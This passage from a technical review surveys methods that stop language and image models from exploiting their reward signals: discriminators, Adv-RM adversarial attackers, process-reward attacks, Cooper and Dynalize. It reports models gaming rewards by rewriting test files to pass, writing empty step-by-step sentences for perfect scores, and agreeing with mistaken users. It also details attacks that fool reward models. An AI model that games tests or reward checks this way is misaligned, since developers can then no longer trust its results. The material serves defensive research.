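| Scores: HPSv3 only | 61.27 | 84.11 | 12.56 | 3.450 |
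| Scores: both | 64.27 | 84.70 | 11.75 | 3.453 |

Ma and colleagues describe the gradient run on HPSv3 alone as reward hacking, because HPSv3 rose while the prompt-following scores degraded. Those scores are lower than with the discriminator alone, by 3.67 points on UniGenBench and 1.99 on DPG-Bench. But they are no lower than after supervised fine-tuning, so on these benchmarks the run with the frozen reward only missed an improvement. The pictures are clearer evidence of hacking, with oversaturated colours and unnatural fine detail that largely disappeared when the discriminator was added.

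In the gradient version, adding the discriminator improved all four measures over HPSv3 alone, including the HPSv3 score. This may be because the discriminator kept the images within a range where HPSv3's gradients still led to better pictures. On UniGenBench, however, adding it closed only about two-thirds of the gap between the HPSv3-only and discriminator-only results.

With numerical scores, adding the discriminator restored most of the lost prompt-following but removed most of the HPSv3 gain. The combined run ended close to the discriminator-only run on every measure, so the frozen reward contributed little. Some of the lost HPSv3 gain may have come from reward hacking, since all three runs had almost the same UnifiedReward score.

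The learned realism score adds little computation. In Ma and colleagues' discriminator-only training with gradients, updating the discriminator took 0.8 seconds of a 52.7-second step, and generating images took most of the rest.

In Ma and colleagues' gradient version without HPSv3, training with a discriminator built on DINOv3, which receives only the image, gave a UniGenBench score of 60.65, compared with 62.17 for a discriminator that also received the prompt. They attribute the weaker result partly to the missing text. With no task reward to check whether the image matched the prompt, the discriminator had to do so, whereas the musical discriminator did not need the melody.

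### Multiplying the scores instead

When the two scores are added, an exploit keeps its task reward however unrealistic it looks. *Right in the Right Way* avoids this by multiplying a fixed reward by $D$, so an output must do well on both. In the worked example, the generator would then produce B 83% of the time, A 17% and C never, for an average true quality of 1.83. But multiplying requires a reward with a meaningful zero, such as a pass-or-fail test result. A Bradley-Terry score doesn't qualify because its zero point is arbitrary.

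They tested the product on an arithmetic puzzle with a deliberate loophole. The model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution with the test file, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. The reward comes from running the returned solution against the returned tests, so the model can earn full marks by rewriting the tests.

With this reward alone, the hacking rate exceeded 96%, both with no KL penalty and at the two penalty strengths tested. With the discriminator, it was 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Hacking appeared briefly around step 30, then fell. The researchers suspect it fell because it had become common enough for the discriminator to recognise as a mark of generated outputs.

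The KL penalty's failure here is informative because Wu and colleagues tested only one fairly weak penalty in their musical ablation. The penalty adds up differences in the probability of individual tokens. A rewritten test file can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one, so it may incur only a small penalty even though the answer as a whole is plainly a cheat.

Adding the scores worked less well than multiplying them on this puzzle because, with addition, a hacked answer still earned its point for passing. The choice made little difference on a bug-fixing task, where edits close to the original program already looked more like human fixes, so the discriminator could guide the generator gradually under either rule.

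Multiplying the fixed reward by the realism score also works when the fixed reward is subjective. For short stories, the fixed reward was a language model's judgement of whether a generated story was better than a human one. Training on this reward alone made more than half the generated stories ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. Adding the discriminator kept the mix of tones much closer to that of the human stories, and the win rate against human stories still rose from 2% to 22%, only slightly below the rate with the fixed reward alone.

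### Does the discriminator need retraining?

Unlike these studies, *AAPA* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2025) paired the task reward with a frozen discriminator. It compared a language model's response, sentence by sentence, with a stronger model's stored response to the same prompt. Adding the discriminator's score to GRPO raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average on two instruction-following benchmarks from 74.1 to 79.6, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 86.9 to 88.2.

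A realism score can therefore help without alternation. The fixed score depends on a different stored answer for every prompt, so it is hard to score well with one stock response. The musical discriminator lacks this protection. If it were frozen, a two-chord accompaniment that had once scored highly would keep doing so however often the generator produced it.

### When unusual outputs are better

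A discriminator learns what is usual among the references, and the worked example showed that this can pull the generator away from the best output. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the realism score, harmony on the test melodies fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity did not improve.

Some bad outputs are also common in the reference data. In the arithmetic puzzle, a tenth of the reference solutions cheated by editing the tests. A perfect discriminator would treat cheating at that rate as normal, and if a generator cheated less often, it would reward the generator for cheating more. The observed cheating rate of 1% is lower than the theory predicts, so developers shouldn't count on getting the same result with other contaminated references.

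The discriminator may also miss faults that seem easy to spot. When Wu and colleagues removed their written rules, the generator began producing chord sequences that broke the basic format, for example by not holding a chord after starting it. No sequence in the datasets does this, but the realism score did not prevent it. Restoring just the penalty for invalid sequences made the output usable again.

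At other times the discriminator detects a difference that hardly matters. When the discriminator for short stories received the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. The researchers replaced the text with brief descriptions of features such as plot and tone. This made training steadier, but they had to decide which features should count.

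Finished songs may be the wrong reference for live music. They seldom show a player recovering from a mistake, so a discriminator trained on them could give low scores to the chords that would help a player do so.

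## Training an attacker to find the reward model's errors

In the schemes described so far, developers discover an error in the reward model only once the generator has begun to exploit it. They can also look for errors in advance by training a separate model, the attacker, to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly. They add these answers to the reward model's training data as negative examples, retrain it, and perhaps attack the new version too, before training the generator they mean to use.

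An attacker may find errors that ordinary over-optimisation misses, because an ordinary generator gets no extra reward for finding bad answers that score well. It raises its score in whatever way is easiest, often by improving its answers. It also tends to settle on one exploit and leave the rest unexplored. In the worked example, output E stayed hidden until annotators had corrected C.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared an over-optimised generator with a purpose-built attacker, using a large reward model as a simulated judge. They trained the generator for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then used its answers as attacks. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored it above an ordinary answer and the judge scored it below that answer. Only about 8% of the generator's answers succeeded, because they were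 often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. The purpose-built attacker succeeded on at least 99% of prompts, though it had four attempts at each and only the most promising one counted.

### How Adv-RM rewards its attacker

The method, called Adv-RM, has to tell the attacker which answers are bad without asking a person about every attempt. It uses a second reward model for this. Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack (the target) and $R_2$ the score from the second one, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the attacker's reward is

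$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, written by the language model the attacker started from. The constant $c$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets less reward than one above it. The attacker must therefore score above the threshold on the target before it can benefit from a low score on the second model.

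Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. At 10, lowering the second model's score by one standard deviation counts as much as raising the target's score by ten standard deviations. The attacker therefore mostly searches for answers that the second model scores very low and the target scores slightly above average.

In the worked example, the target scores A, B, C and E at 1, 2, 3 and 2.5. If the four are equally likely at first, the threshold is about 2.1, and only C and E pass it. Suppose the second model scores C at 0.5 and E at 0. Ignoring the rescaling, and with $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is $3 - 5 = -2$ for C and 2.5 for E, so training pushes it towards E even though the target scores C higher. The attacker will probably still produce C at some point during training, and Adv-RM collects attacks from the whole run.

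A filter then discards weak attacks, keeping an answer only if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.

The attacker succeeded less often when any part of the design was removed or changed. Under a stricter test, which required the judge's score to be very low and not just lower than the ordinary answer's, the full method succeeded 93% of the time. The rate fell to 73% without the filter and to 16% with equal weights for the two reward models. Without the threshold it was zero, presumably because the attacker could then earn its reward by writing answers that both models scored very low.

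Each surviving attack becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair. The preferred answer is an ordinary one from the starting language model, chosen from those that the target scores above average for the prompt. The target ranks all these pairs the wrong way round, so each one adds a lot to the Bradley-Terry loss. Bukharin and colleagues add the pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and then attack that model.

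The ordinary answers used as reference examples don't need to be excellent. An attacker is rewarded for writing bad answers, so its output, unlike that of an improving generator, should remain worse than even a mediocre reference answer.

### Repeated prompts and missing punctuation

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that were then near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Four annotators judged about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, as judged by the annotators and by two language models.

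| Target | Over-optimised generator, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% | Rewards an answer that repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% | Rewards long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% | Rewards text without punctuation |

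With so few pairs, the figures of 83% and 79% are uncertain by about ten points either way, but the lead over the over-optimised generator is far larger. Llama 405B correctly rated only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model as worse answers. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attacks may fool language-model judges too, so a developer who used one to check them could discard many useful attacks.

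The errors were specific to each reward model. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so a developer can't rely on attacks found against someone else's model. The attacker also searches only among texts that a language model readily writes. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) scrambled the attacker's words before scoring them, and got a top-ranked reward model to score complete gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

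### Training on the repaired reward model

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models but did their retraining on a smaller scale, with 8-billion-parameter reward models. They then used these to train generators of the same size. After two rounds of attack and retraining, their attacker no longer succeeded, and further rounds helped the generator little. Adding about 1,000 pairs produced the best generator. Adding more made it worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them.

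Adv-RM mainly improved stability. In the experiments with real preference data, where other models judged quality, the generator stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the simulated setting, its peak quality rose only slightly. A developer who can measure true quality reliably and stop training at the peak therefore gains little from Adv-RM. It is more useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is, but it takes about three times as much computing as standard training.

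The score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. Even that difference is hard to interpret, because the researchers used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoints to keep. A large gain would have been surprising, since the benchmark doesn't consist of answers written to fool a particular reward model.

RRM, a simpler method, came fairly close to Adv-RM's performance. It adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts instead of training an attacker. Generator training was less stable with RRM than with Adv-RM, but RRM's results suggest that some of the benefit comes from giving the reward model any clearly bad answers, since ordinary preference data contain few.

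The attacker's failure after two rounds is also limited evidence of robustness, because it involves only one kind of attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models against one kind of attack at a time and tested them on others. Most of their attacks edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps until it outscored the preferred one.

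Token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients initially succeeded against 95% of answers. Training on such swaps reduced this to 68%, but swaps proposed by a separate language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. Inserting an irrelevant sentence raised a good answer's score in 2.3% of cases. Training on such insertions reduced this to 0.03%, while training on any other single attack left it at about 2%.

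Tamber and colleagues did not test Adv-RM's attacks, so reward models repaired with Adv-RM might transfer better than theirs. They also trained one reward model against several attacks together, which gave the broadest protection but only modestly improved the final generator. A language-model judge preferred this generator's answers in 46% of comparisons and preferred those of a generator trained on an unprotected reward model in 40%, with the rest tied. With a weaker KL penalty, the figures were 46% and 43%.

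### Does disagreement mean a bad answer?

Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if one reward model scores it high and another scores it very low. Nobody checks the labels on the new pairs, so if the assumption is wrong, retraining trains the reward model to give good answers low scores.

The assumption held almost every time in the simulated setting. Human judgements supported it less strongly, since about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models were not clearly worse than the ordinary answers. Some of these may be ties, because annotators could call a pair equal, and a tie would do less harm as training data than a reversed preference. The annotators also judged attacks on the leading models rather than the pairs used for retraining, where the error rate could differ.

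Among ordinary answers, disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to quality. It became informative only when it was strong, among the attacker's extreme outputs. The poor result with equal weights fits this, because an attacker can widen a simple gap between the scores by finding an answer that both models score highly but one scores far higher. Such an answer may well be good.

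There is also a reason to expect extreme disagreement to mean a bad answer. Far more texts are bad than brilliant, so a model that searches for something strange will usually find something bad. But the attacker is optimising against the second reward model as well, in the downward direction, and that model has errors of its own. Suppose it unfairly dislikes short answers. A brief, correct answer that the target rightly approves of would then count as a successful attack, and retraining would pass the second model's prejudice on to the target. The danger should grow if the attacker is capable enough to write good answers that the second model can't recognise. (A bad answer that both models like earns the attacker nothing, so the method misses it.)

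Pathmanathan and Huang (*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, 2025) avoid the second reward model. They start with a generator trained to give good answers. At each step, they choose among its most probable next tokens, mainly according to which one lowers the reward model's score, so the result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. To get bad answers that the reward model overrates, they train a second generator on reversed preferences and steer it towards high scores.

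This method, REFORM, can therefore correct answers that the reward model scores too low, which Adv-RM does not search for. Its labels depend on a different assumption, that an answer stays good even when REFORM has chosen the words to lower its score. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check this assumption, and suggest collecting human labels for the new pairs when a developer can afford them.

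A third option is to train a classifier to recognise exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze the reward model and train an attacker against it, together with a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. They reward the attacker for getting a high score and for evading the classifier. When they later train the generator, they multiply each score by a power of the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is genuine.

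They also retrained a reward model on their attacker's outputs, which allows a comparison with Adv-RM. The table shows how often a Llama-3.1-8B generator misbehaved after training with each method.

| Behaviour | Original reward model | Adv-RM | Retrained on the new attacks | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Gaming the tests in coding tasks | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

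The new attacks were better training data than Adv-RM's by four or five points, which suggests that disagreement between reward models is a usable but imperfect guide to their errors. The classifier made a bigger difference. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is because retraining is a one-time fix that the generator can eventually get around, but their classifier is also frozen while the generator trains, so this can't be the full explanation. Detecting exploits with a dedicated classifier may be easier than correcting a single score that must also rank ordinary answers.

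### Corrupting the steps of a solution

In mathematics, a program can often check whether an attack contains an error. This helps with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer and are also easy to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator on competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With a Skywork model, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%, and the generator wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With a Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The generator learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistakes because it makes no mathematical claims.

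*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains an attacker to introduce errors into correct solutions. The attacker rewrites a correct step, and the reward model classifies the new step as correct or incorrect, given the question and the earlier steps. The payoffs are as follows.

| Attacker's step | Reward model's verdict | Attacker's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
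|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The attacker gets the highest reward when the reward model misses its error, but even a detected error gets a higher reward than leaving the step correct. In an earlier game of this type, *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker lost a point whether its error was detected or it left the step correct.

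The two methods also define an error differently. Chen and colleagues had a language model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They counted the altered step as wrong only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. Two rounds of their game raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in reasoning, from 70.8% to 77.7%.

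Juneja and colleagues instead use a program that compares the altered step with the correct one from the dataset. The altered step must stay close to the original in length and wording. The program then checks for faults such as a changed numerical value, a division by zero or inconsistent units. This method doesn't rely on a second reward model, but it needs a worked solution to every training problem.

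The attacker and the reward model are both Llama-3.1-8B models, and they take turns of five updates each. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and half are errors from current and earlier versions of the attacker. The errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about rolling a die whose numbers change after the first roll, the attacker miscounted the odd faces early in training. Later it calculated the probability correctly for each of two cases but gave them equal weight when averaging, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

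Unlike a GAN's discriminator, this reward model can in principle learn to classify every step correctly, because it judges whether a step is correct, not who wrote it.

### What the equilibrium theorems establish

Juneja and colleagues add a KL penalty and a bonus for varied behaviour to both players' payoffs, then prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The proof follows from a standard theorem because there are finitely many possible steps of limited length and the expected payoffs change continuously with the strategies.

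A second theorem says that training approaches the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that a bound on the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor with each update. It applies to an optimiser called optimistic gradient descent-ascent,

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big),$$

where $z$ holds both players' parameters, $F$ gives the direction that raises each player's loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. Including the previous gradient damps the kind of circling seen in the one-parameter GAN.

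The proof requires the whole game to satisfy a condition called strong monotonicity. Juneja and colleagues infer that it does because the added terms make each player's payoff strongly concave (dome-shaped) in that player's own strategy. That inference is valid when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which isn't true of the payoffs in the table.

Gradient updates can diverge even when each player's payoff is strongly concave in that player's own choice. For example, suppose two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$, and each receives $xy$ minus 0.005 times the square of their own number. If both start at 1 and follow their gradients, the numbers grow without limit. Stronger penalties would prevent this, but Juneja and colleagues set both of their coefficients to only 0.01, against payoffs of 1.

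They acknowledge in a footnote that an equilibrium among strategies need not correspond to any setting of the networks' weights, and they don't claim to reach an equilibrium. The better evidence for the optimiser is an experiment with one of the solvers, in which replacing the optimiser with ordinary updates lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 85.2% to 79.2%.

### Gains on new problems

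Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by using it to guide four language models through mathematics problems, with up to five attempts at each step. The strongest competing model was ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on solutions found by automated search. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four language models.

| Benchmark | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
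| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% |

The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points, but the average calculated from its individual scores is 2.3. The adversarial reward model did slightly worse on MATH500, which resembles the training problems. All of the gain came from the four less familiar benchmarks, where an attacker that keeps producing new errors should help most.

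Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to score individual steps. It did much worse than their own method, averaging 59.9% compared with 81.8% when Gemma-3-27B was the solver. Adv-RM's designers built it to score whole answers, so this is weak evidence about how well it works in its intended setting.

The experiment more relevant to reward hacking trained a generator, Gemma-3-12B, on the finished reward model. It reached 86.8% on MATH500 and 58.6% on JEEBench, compared with 83.0% and 51.6% when trained on ReST-MCTS, and 80.0% and 48.2% when rewarded only for the final answer. But the runs with process reward models also included a reward for a correct final answer, which would have penalised many exploits even if the process reward model scored them highly.

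The reward model still accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their attacker rarely produced such errors. The attacker's output also had to stay close to a correct step, so it could not have produced the empty sentence that received full marks from the Qwen model.

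## Correcting the reward with checkable answers and written penalties

If every training problem comes with a known answer, a program can supply corrections to the reward throughout the generator's training, without an attacker or new human labels. Cooper does this for mathematics problems. Dynalize is meant for tasks such as counselling and fiction, where no program can check the output. It uses a language model to write penalties for bad habits that the reward model encourages.

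### One step of Cooper

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines a rule-based checker with a learned reward model to mark solutions. The checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. It is hard to exploit, but it often fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format. The reward model handles varied formats better, but the generator can exploit it.

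The reward model, VerifyRM, is a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters that takes the question, the reference answer and the generated solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. It was trained on about 58,700 solutions on which the checker and a separate language model had agreed. On the mathematics part of VerifyBench, a benchmark for systems that grade answers, VerifyRM was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the checker.

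Each training step updates both the generator and VerifyRM:

1. The generator writes 16 solutions to each question in the batch.
2. VerifyRM scores the solutions, and GRPO compares the scores within each group of 16.
3. The checker marks the same solutions, and Cooper picks one at random from those that pass.
4. An assistant language model rewrites this solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the checker accepts the new version, the assistant tries again.
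5. Cooper updates the generator using the scores from step 2, then updates VerifyRM on the pair from steps 3 and 4.

The update to VerifyRM minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, with the correct solution as the winner. Cooper skips the question if it can't build a valid pair. The assistant is a copy of the starting generator, so the wrong solutions bring in no knowledge from a stronger model. (A related method, *RL Tango*, also interleaves the two sides but trains its verifier by reinforcement learning.)

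### Why missed right answers do little harm

Hong, Yan and colleagues tested the checker on 1,098 solutions, half of them correct. It accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions, so its recall was only 63%.

When the checker rejects a solution, Cooper leaves it out when choosing a positive example but never treats it as wrong. Rejecting a correct solution may therefore lose a training pair, but it doesn't create a false label. Suppose that four of the 16 solutions are right and the checker has a 37% chance of rejecting each. If these errors are independent, it rejects all four only 2% of the time. In practice the errors probably cluster on questions with awkward answers, so Cooper will lose more pairs than this.

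Wrongly rejecting correct answers is more harmful when the checker's verdict is itself the reward, because training then discourages those answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that three widely used checkers had a precision above 99% but an average recall of 86% on a strong model's solutions. Recall fell as the models that wrote the solutions became stronger.

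Even as a reward, though, a marker that is too strict seems safer than one that is too generous. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. A generator had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program identified which features of the request had determined the decision. One deliberately flawed marker checked only whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision, and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The generator learned to cite nearly every feature. Its score from this marker reached 0.94, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

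Markers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as markers that underrated them, for the same amount of error in ranking. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. However, a marker with random errors that usually scored explanations too low also left the generator worse than it started.

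Cooper's labels are less reliable for wrong solutions than for right ones. The checker's rejection is weak evidence of an error, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected in the test (28%) were right. Mislabelling should be much rarer in Cooper because the assistant is instructed to write a wrong solution, but Hong, Yan and colleagues don't report how many of its solutions were really wrong.

The wrong solutions also come from the assistant, so the generator's own exploits never enter the retraining data as negative examples. In the other schemes, the exploit itself becomes the losing side of a comparison. Cooper's defence must therefore be less direct. Training on the assistant's errors may help VerifyRM reject other bad solutions, or VerifyRM's scores may keep shifting before the generator can settle on an exploit. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

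### The collapse of the frozen reward model

Hong, Yan and colleagues trained two small generators with each kind of reward. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.9% for the frozen Qwen run, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

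Training on the frozen reward model made both generators much worse than they were at the start. In the Qwen run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, fell from 58% to below 52%, and the finished model scored 29.7%. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and MATH500 accuracy ended at 58.05%. The frozen run had briefly matched Cooper's final accuracy on this benchmark, so a developer who stopped it just before the collapse would have lost very little.

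VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed close to 89.7% throughout Cooper's training. The updates prevented the collapse but did not make VerifyRM noticeably better at grading a fixed set of solutions, so accuracy on such a set is a poor measure of how easily a generator can exploit a reward model.

Cooper's lead over the checker alone is only half a point, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The experiments strongly support updating a reward model if developers use one, but offer much weaker support for using one where a checker is available.

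Developers can also combine a checker with a frozen model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues consulted a small language model only when the checker rejected an answer. A 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 57.3% accuracy with this combination, compared with 55.0% with the checker alone. The gains aren't directly comparable with Cooper's because the generator and data were different, but Cooper's experiments didn't include a comparison with this obvious alternative.

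Some frozen models were exploited and others were not. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model to mark answers, its accuracy improved, but after about 450 iterations the generator learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the model accepted. The rewards from xVerify, a classifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgements throughout training. They recommend classifiers for this reason, but Cooper's generators exploited a frozen VerifyRM, which is also a classifier.

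### Writing penalties as habits appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced Dynalize for tasks without checkable answers. It leaves the reward model's weights alone and subtracts points for specific habits. At training step $t$, output $y$ to prompt $x$ earns

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,n_t(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ is the number of habits on the current penalty list that a language-model judge finds in the output. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

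Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent outputs with their reward-model scores. It looks for flaws in outputs that scored above the average for their prompt, because training reinforces those outputs. It can add one penalty at a time, and only with evidence from at least two prompts. Another check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones. Dynalize drops a penalty after any step in which no sampled output triggers it. The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't hold up training. The judge has to read every output, so Baldo and colleagues used a smaller model for that role.

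Even a correct half-point penalty may be too small to stop a bad habit that the reward model strongly favours. In the worked example, the exploit C scores 3 and the better output B scores 2. One penalty leaves C half a point ahead, two produce a tie, and three put B ahead.

### Counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counselling, the generator wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the generator wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from readers' preferences. They measured true quality with outside benchmarks scored by language models.

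| Task | Training | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, Dynalize's final score was higher than the best score from the runs without penalties, so stopping those runs early would not have matched it. Dynalize's scores still fell slightly after their peak. The reward model gave higher rewards to outputs from the runs without penalties than to Dynalize's.

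The habits were easy to recognise. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. The proposer can act only on habits that already appear in the outputs, so the generator always starts using an exploit before a penalty can cover it.

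The proposer, GLM 5.2, also graded the outputs on both benchmarks, which could favour a generator trained to avoid what GLM 5.2 marks down. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations, and both also put Dynalize well ahead. The team didn't repeat this check for the stories, and no people judged the results of either task.

Much of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Many of the penalties target these same faults. Averaged over the last quarter of training, Dynalize led by 1.14 points on this criterion and by about 0.29 on the other four. On those four, it led the best checkpoint without penalties by only 0.10. The paper compares single runs, so a difference of that size is uncertain.

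### Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits

Baldo and colleagues tested in counselling whether a list of exploited habits, with examples of each, could help repair a reward model. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and had a reward-model score in the top quarter, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model.

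A generator trained on the new reward model alone still over-optimised. Its MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Adding Dynalize to the new reward model improved MindEval results, so the penalties still helped after retraining.

Several of the 15 habits found in this run were also among the original 20. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same name, and both include restating the patient's words at length, lecturing on the clinical rationale and turning questions into multiple choice. Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 habits as "mostly different" from the original 20, and conclude that the generator will probably find new exploits after any repair. But the repeated habits may be original errors that retraining failed to remove, which is a different problem from the generator finding new ones.

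The paper doesn't show how well the new reward model penalizes the old bad habits. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 78.61%, up from 78.48%, but this is weak evidence because the test set may contain few examples of those habits. The labels could also be flawed. A language-model judge decided which replies contained a bad habit, and the old reward model helped choose the preferred replies, so the new model may have inherited some of the old model's preferences. A rejected reply could also have been the better one overall if its only fault was an opening "Okay".

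Fein, Lamparth and colleagues also found, in *One Bias After Another*, that known errors persist. Five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three.

The result is good evidence that retraining the reward model once, even on thousands of targeted examples, may not be enough. It is much weaker evidence against alternation, because Baldo and colleagues then froze the reward model for a full training run. Iterated RLHF would collect new comparisons from the second generator and retrain the reward model again. Comparing iterated RLHF with Dynalize would require several rounds with the same labelling budget, which this experiment doesn't include.

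### A checker or a judge

Cooper's corrections are only as reliable as its checker, and Dynalize's depend on two language models, one to decide what counts as a flaw and another to find it. Cooper's checker mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, which Cooper can tolerate. But the checker compares only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning can still become a positive example.

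A judge can assess far more than a final answer, but the generator may learn to exploit the judge as well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge that supplied the training reward. When the judge favoured certain words or self-praise, the reward kept rising while an unbiased version of it stalled or fell. Dynalize is less exposed to this because its judge can only subtract points, so a generator that evades every penalty gets only the reward model's ordinary score.

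Even a better judge can miss flaws that the written criteria leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which strong judges preferred the trained model when they marked against written criteria, but judges without criteria preferred the model from before training. Dynalize can add a missing flaw to its list during training, but only if the proposer recognises it as a flaw.

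Wrongly penalising good replies may be the greater risk. In counselling, the reward model represents the preferences of clinical psychologists, and each penalty allows a general-purpose language model's output to override those preferences. One penalty applies to replies that reassure a patient that an exercise won't be a burden. Some psychologists may have preferred those replies for good reason, and Baldo and colleagues did not ask any psychologists to review the list of penalties.

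## When to update each side, and how the loop fails

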